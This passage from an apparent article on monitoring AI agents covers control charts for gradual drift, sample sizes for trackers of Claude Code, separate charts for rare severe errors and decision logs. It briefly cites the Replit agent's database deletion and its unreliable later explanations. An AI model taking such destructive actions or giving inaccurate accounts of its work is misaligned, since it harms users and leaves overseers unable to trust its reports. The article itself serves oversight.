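Here xₜ is the score on day t, in percent, and S starts at zero. At a true rate of 90%, S keeps falling back towards zero. At 85%, it rises by an average of at least 2.5 points a day. An alarm set at 17 points gives roughly as many false alarms as the daily limit but detects the drop to 85% in about a week. The daily chart is still useful because it can detect a sudden collapse the same day.

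Marginlab, an independent tracker, runs 50 software tasks a day through Claude Code itself. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change needed for statistical significance as about 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400. A commenter on frontpage pointed out a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month, which is too small to establish from a single day's results. A tracker of this size would have missed the 3% drop from Anthropic's prompt change, because the change lasted only four days and 200 tasks can reliably show only a difference of about 7 points.

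A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tests, suggested in the same discussion that the tracker should run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would help, but these calculations understate how sensitive a fixed suite already is, because it compares results on the same tasks, as Milletarì and Kundu did. If the agent always passes 40 of the 50 tasks and passes the other ten half the time, its average is still 90%, but the standard error is 3.2 points instead of 4.2. If its success rate on those ten tasks then falls to 25%, the overall rate drops to 85%, and detecting the drop takes about 275 runs before it and 275 after, instead of 680 each.

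Operators can also get too many false alarms. One chart with a false alarm every 310 days is manageable, but an operator who watches 20 such independent charts will get one about every 16 days. After several false alarms, people tend to ignore the next alarm.

### Severe errors need a chart of their own

A control chart would miss a single failure like the Replit deletion. One such failure in 50 runs lowers the day's success rate by two points, which is less than half a standard error. On a five-point scale, an agent that averages 4.2 on 49 answers and gets a 1 for telling a customer to do something dangerous still averages 4.14 across all 50. The 0.06-point drop is far too small to trigger Yash's 0.3-point rule.

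An operator should stop the agent after a single deletion, whatever the average. For errors that are serious but survivable, the operator can chart the number of errors or the time between them. Suppose an agent issues 100 refunds a day and normally sends one in 2,000 to the wrong person. That is an average of one error every 20 days, and the chance of two or more on the same day is about 0.1%. Two misdirected refunds in a day are therefore good evidence that something has changed, although they would reduce that day's success rate for refunds by only two percentage points.

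### Separating bad decisions from bad luck

A good decision can turn out badly, so outcomes alone can mislead an operator about whether an agent is getting worse. With a decision log, the operator can judge each decision separately from its outcome. The software records the first five entries below before the agent acts and adds the outcome later.

| Entry | Example from an imaginary shop |
|---|---|
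| Goal | Have enough food for Saturday's street festival |
| Information available | The city has approved the festival, and rain is possible |
| Alternatives | Order no extra sandwiches, 50 or 100 |
| Stated confidence | 80% that the festival will go ahead |
| Action | Order 100 sandwiches for $300 |
| Outcome | The organisers cancelled because of rain, and the shop lost $300 |

If the festival had gone ahead, the shop would have sold the sandwiches for $800 and made a $500 profit. The expected profit was 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $300 = $340, so ordering was a good decision if 80% was a reasonable estimate. If a cancellation notice had been unread in the agent's inbox, the same order would have been a bad decision. The software should record both what the agent read and what it could have looked up.

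A bad decision is easier to miss when it turns out well. An agent that pays a refund without checking the customer's identity has made a bad decision even if the customer is genuine. A reviewer who counts only outcomes would record a success, and the agent could repeat the mistake hundreds of times before it paid a thief. Reviewers should grade the decision before seeing how it turned out, to avoid hindsight bias.

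One lost bet on a festival doesn't show that an agent is declining, but a long series of bets can. If an agent states 80% confidence in 50 independent decisions and only 30 turn out as predicted, it is very likely overconfident rather than unlucky.

The software has to write the log as the agent works, because an agent's later explanations can be unreliable, as the Replit agent's were. Even reasons the agent records before acting may be incomplete, so the log should also include its tool calls, the versions of the model, prompt and surrounding software, and settings such as reasoning effort. With those details beside each edit, benvanik could have checked whether Claude began reading fewer files when Anthropic changed something or when the work changed.
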